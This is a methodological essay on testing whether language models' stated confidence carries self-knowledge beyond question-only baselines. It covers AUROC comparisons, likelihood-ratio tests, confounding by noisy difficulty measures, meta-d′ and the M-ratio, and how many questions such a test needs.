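Nobody knows in advance which baseline will be strongest, so researchers should try several, such as a subject-heading rule, a count of digits and words, nearest-neighbour search, and classifiers trained on small and large embeddings. They should pick whichever baseline or combination does best on the tuning set, and record the choice before they open the test set. They should make choices about the model's side of the comparison in the same way, including the wording of the confidence prompt and the rating scale.

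All of this depends on marking answers correctly. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that an automatic marker rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's because they appeared inside longer sentences. With better marking, Mistral-7B's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 43% to 56%, and it dropped from first to third among four models in how informative its confidence was. Cacioli withdrew a finding from an earlier version of the paper that less accurate models had more informative confidence.

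### The baseline has seen the answers marked

A trained baseline has learned from answers labeled correct or incorrect, while a model that states its confidence has not. If the baseline performs better, a critic could object that this training gave it an unfair advantage.

The objection doesn't matter if the claim is only that confidence is useful, because a company with marked answers can use them. For stronger claims, the researcher should also fit the model's confidence on the same marked answers. Rescaling the confidence scores isn't enough, because it doesn't change their order, and AUROC depends only on order.

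To improve AUROC, the fitting has to be able to change how answers are ranked by confidence. One way is to train a classifier on several confidence signals, such as the stated percentage, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. Another is to fine-tune the model to predict its own correctness, as Kadavath and colleagues did. Seo and colleagues fitted their confidence measure on marked answers, but the only setting that affected AUROC was how many of the most likely tokens to average, from 1 to 30. By comparison, their probe of Llama-3-8B had more than 400,000 adjustable weights.

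The researcher should then repeat the comparison with different numbers of marked answers and plot the results. These AUROCs are invented:

| Marked answers | Question-only baseline | Confidence without training | Model trained to predict itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

A company would do better with the model's untrained confidence if it had 100 marked answers, but with the baseline if it had 1,000. The objection explains why the baseline overtakes the untrained confidence, but not why the trained model beats the baseline, since both learned from the same answers. The trained model's lead over the baseline falls from 0.09 with 100 answers to 0.02 with 1,000, which suggests that much of the larger lead came from the baseline having too little data.

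The first row needs a different baseline because a classifier with no marked answers has nothing to learn from, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about which subjects people find hard. The researcher should ask another language model, one not trained on the target's marked answers, how likely the target is to answer each question correctly. If it also scores 0.70, the target's early lead comes from general knowledge about difficulty.

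### Why subtracting AUROCs misleads

An AUROC lead of 0.02 over a baseline of 0.80 may reflect more information than it seems to. Suppose a baseline and a model's confidence each have an AUROC of 0.75. Suppose also that their scores follow bell curves with the same spread for right and wrong answers, and that the two signals are independent within each group. The difference in AUROC is zero, even though the confidence adds information that the baseline lacks.

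But the two signals together do better than either alone. An AUROC of 0.75 means that the average score for right answers is 0.95 standard deviations higher than the average for wrong ones. Adding the signals doubles the distance between the averages but multiplies the spread by only √2, so the distance becomes 1.35 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.83.

Subtracting the baseline's 0.75 from the combined 0.83 credits the confidence with 0.08, although by itself it scores 0.25 above chance. The credit also depends on the strength of the baseline:

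| Baseline alone | Baseline and confidence | Credit to confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The confidence signal is the same in every row. Medical statisticians have met this problem when adding a new test to established ones. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* calls it a paradox that a statistically significant marker can fail to raise the AUROC much, especially when the existing model is already good.

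The same arithmetic affects how to interpret the Approximate Question-side Effect, which Seo and colleagues subtract from a probe's AUROC. On ParaRel, the difference rose from 0.06 to 0.13 when the test moved to new domains. If the probe captured everything in the baseline plus an independent, normally distributed signal from the model, that signal would have an AUROC of about 0.78 in the original domains and 0.69 in the new ones. It would therefore have weakened even though the difference grew.

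### Adding confidence to the baseline

A better test than subtracting scores is whether confidence improves predictions that already use the baseline. Subtraction compares how much two sources reveal about an outcome, but it doesn't measure what one adds to the other. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures this for probes by training two classifiers on the baseline's information. One also receives the model's hidden state, and the other receives zeros in its place. If the first classifier does better, the hidden state must supply something that the baseline's information didn't.

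When the model's confidence is a single number, a logistic regression is enough:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × baseline + c × confidence

Here *p* is the probability that the answer is correct, and "baseline" is the baseline's prediction, expressed as log-odds. The researcher fits the equation with and without the last term. Under the likelihood-ratio test, the improvement is significant at the 5% level if twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds 3.84. The questions used for this must be separate from those used to train the baseline, because a classifier's predictions look too good on its training questions, which would distort the weight the regression gives them.

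DeLong's test, the usual way to compare the AUROCs of the two fitted equations, can miss an improvement that the likelihood-ratio test would detect. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, compared the two tests in simulated studies of 500 patients. When the new marker was useless, the likelihood-ratio test wrongly found an improvement about 5% of the time, as designed, and DeLong's test did so less than 1% of the time. When the marker had modest value and the baseline was the strongest they tried, the likelihood-ratio test detected the improvement in 60% of simulations and DeLong's test in only 10%.

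The same thing happened in a real study that Vickers and colleagues cite. Body mass index was a significant predictor of high-grade prostate cancer after adjusting for the established measures (p = 0.001), but adding it raised the AUROC only from 0.718 to 0.725, and a test of the difference between the AUROCs gave p = 0.6.

DeLong's test works properly for comparing two separate scores, such as a model's stated confidence and a baseline that uses only the question. A company that can use only one score can use this comparison to choose between them. A researcher can use the regression to check whether the stated confidence contains information that the baseline lacks, which is possible even when the baseline has the higher AUROC.

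A statistically significant result can still be too small to matter. Vickers and colleagues recommend first testing the new predictor in the regression, then measuring how much it raises the AUROC, and finally measuring how much it improves decisions. The last two steps require questions that were not used to fit the regression.

### When difficulty is measured imperfectly

The regression can show that confidence adds predictive information to a particular baseline. Concluding that this is model-side information also requires assuming that the baseline captures everything about the question that helps predict the result. Partial correlations, such as those Ackerman used in the Delegate Game, require the same assumption about their control variables.

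Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show that controlling for a noisy measure of a confounder can leave some of its effect in place. In their example, people buy more ice cream on hot days, and more people drown in swimming pools. In a simulation of 120 days, ice cream sales and drownings had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a noisy measure of temperature, reduced it only to 0.33, which was still highly significant. This false association appeared in 92% of 10,000 simulations.

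Difficulty plays the part of temperature in a metacognition test. Suppose a model's confidence and its correctness each have a correlation of 0.5 with how easy a question is, and have nothing else in common. The correlation between them will be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Now suppose the researcher controls for human ratings of difficulty with a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half of the variation in the ratings is noise. The partial correlation is

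(0.25 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) = 0.14

A model with no self-knowledge therefore appears to have some. With 100 questions, a correlation of 0.14 is about 1.4 standard errors from zero, which a researcher would probably dismiss as noise. With 1,000 questions, it is about 4.5 standard errors from zero. Larger samples make the false finding more convincing because the correlation is real, even though it isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

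The regression has the same weakness. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that researchers use the same statistical test to control for a confounder and to check whether a predictor adds anything. Imperfect measurement matters when the researcher treats the baseline as a stand-in for difficulty itself. It does no harm if the claim is only that confidence improves on this baseline, because the company has to use the baseline with its imperfections.

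One remedy is to measure difficulty more reliably by averaging several measures. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* measures, each with reliability *r*, as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If one other model's result on a question measures its difficulty with a reliability of 0.4, the average over six models has a reliability of 0.8. In the example, this would cut the false partial correlation from 0.14 to about 0.06. The formula assumes that the models' errors are independent, so six closely related models would help less. If the other models have learned the same facts as the target, controlling for their results can also remove some real model-side information.

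Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the relationship with the underlying quantity while allowing for noise in its measurement. These require an estimate of the control's reliability. To get one, a researcher can split the other AI models into two groups and check how well the groups' difficulty scores agree. If the estimate is doubtful, the researcher can report how unreliable the control would have to be for the result to disappear.

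### What meta-d′ corrects for

Psychologists use meta-d′ to correct for difficulty, but it addresses a different problem, which is that AUROC tends to rise as a task gets easier.

It starts from d′, a measure of how well someone does on a task with two options, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. The hit rate is the share of positive reviews they call positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative reviews they call positive. The formula is

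d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give a d′ of about 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer, who used all the available evidence when rating confidence, would need to produce the observed ratings. If it is 1.5, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, called the M-ratio, is 0.75. By the usual interpretation, a ratio below 1 means that the confidence ratings lose some of the evidence behind the decisions.

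The correction can change which model looks better. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium three two-option tasks: judging the sentiment of a sentence, telling whether it came from speech or writing, and detecting whether a "the" had been deleted. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. The AUROCs of the models' confidence largely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. DeepSeek's confidence had a higher AUROC on the sentiment task than Mistral's did on the speech-or-writing task, but Mistral had the higher M-ratio.

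*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compares 17 measures, using data from people who made simple visual judgements. Between the hardest and easiest conditions, AUROC rose by 2.29 standard deviations on average, while the M-ratio fell by only 0.18. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ worked less well than dividing meta-d′ by d′, as the M-ratio does, because subtraction overcorrected. Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as a default, although no measure was independent of everything it should be. The M-ratio becomes unstable when accuracy is below about 69%, and a person's score on one day poorly predicted their score on another.

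None of these measures removes question-side cues. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) gives an extreme example. Half the trials show an obvious pattern, which people always judge correctly. The other half show nothing, so people guess and are right half the time, which makes overall accuracy 75%. Someone who gives high confidence when a pattern is visible and low confidence otherwise has an AUROC of 0.83. If every trial had the same intermediate difficulty, an ideal observer with 75% accuracy would reach only about 0.71.

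The M-ratio in this example would therefore be above 1. Liu and colleagues explain that such a value is taken to mean that confidence draws on information beyond what drove the decision. Here, the extra information is only whether the screen was blank, which any observer in the room could also see. In data from 31 people, Rahnev and Fleming found that including every level of contrast instead of only the most common one raised the M-ratio by 0.18, while d′ stayed about the same. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions can raise a language model's M-ratio in the same way. Rahnev advises using a single difficulty level and not assuming that a ratio above or below 1 means information has been gained or lost.

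Open-ended questions cause a separate problem because they don't have two options from which to calculate d′. Cacioli originally used "correct" and "incorrect" as the options, but then d′ and meta-d′ depend on the same table of confidence and correctness, so the M-ratio stays near 1 whatever the model does. The revised paper instead measures how much confidence reduces uncertainty about correctness, as a share of the total uncertainty. This works for any kind of question, but it ranked the four models exactly as AUROC did, and a model can also score well by recognising hard topics. Researchers still need a question-only baseline with either this measure or AUROC.

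### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a model answers 1,000 test questions and gets half of them right. Its confidence has an AUROC of 0.78, and the baseline the researcher chose in advance has an AUROC of 0.75. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.015.

Both predictors face the same questions, so their errors partly cancel. An unlucky set of questions tends to lower both scores. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is

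√(0.015² + 0.015² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.015²) = 0.015

The lead of 0.03 is therefore about two standard errors, just enough for significance at the 5% level. If the researcher had ignored the correlation, the standard error would have been 0.021 and the lead would not have been significant. DeLong's test estimates the correlation from the data, as *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains. Alternatively, the researcher can draw many random samples of the questions, with replacement, and recalculate both AUROCs on each sample.

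If the true lead is 0.03, a test with 1,000 questions will find a significant difference only about half the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 2,000 questions. If the true lead is 0.01, close to the average self-advantage in Xiao and colleagues' comparison of Llama and Qwen, reaching 80% takes about 18,000. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, even an observed lead of 0.06 would be less than two standard errors.

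These figures also show why evaluators have to choose the baseline before the test. Suppose five baselines are equally good, and their estimated AUROCs have the standard errors and correlations given above. The best of the five on the test set will score about 0.012 too high on average, so a model's true lead of 0.03 would look like about 0.018. Choosing the best of five confidence prompts on the test set would exaggerate the model's score by the same amount.

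The calculation treats the questions as independent, which they often aren't. ParaRel's stricter test has 13,974 prompts, but they come from only 16 domains. If the model happens to be unusually good at judging itself in two of those domains, that may affect the results on thousands of prompts. To find out whether the lead would hold in other domains, the researcher should resample whole domains instead of single questions. The margin of error will usually be wider, and adding prompts from the same 16 domains will do little to narrow it.
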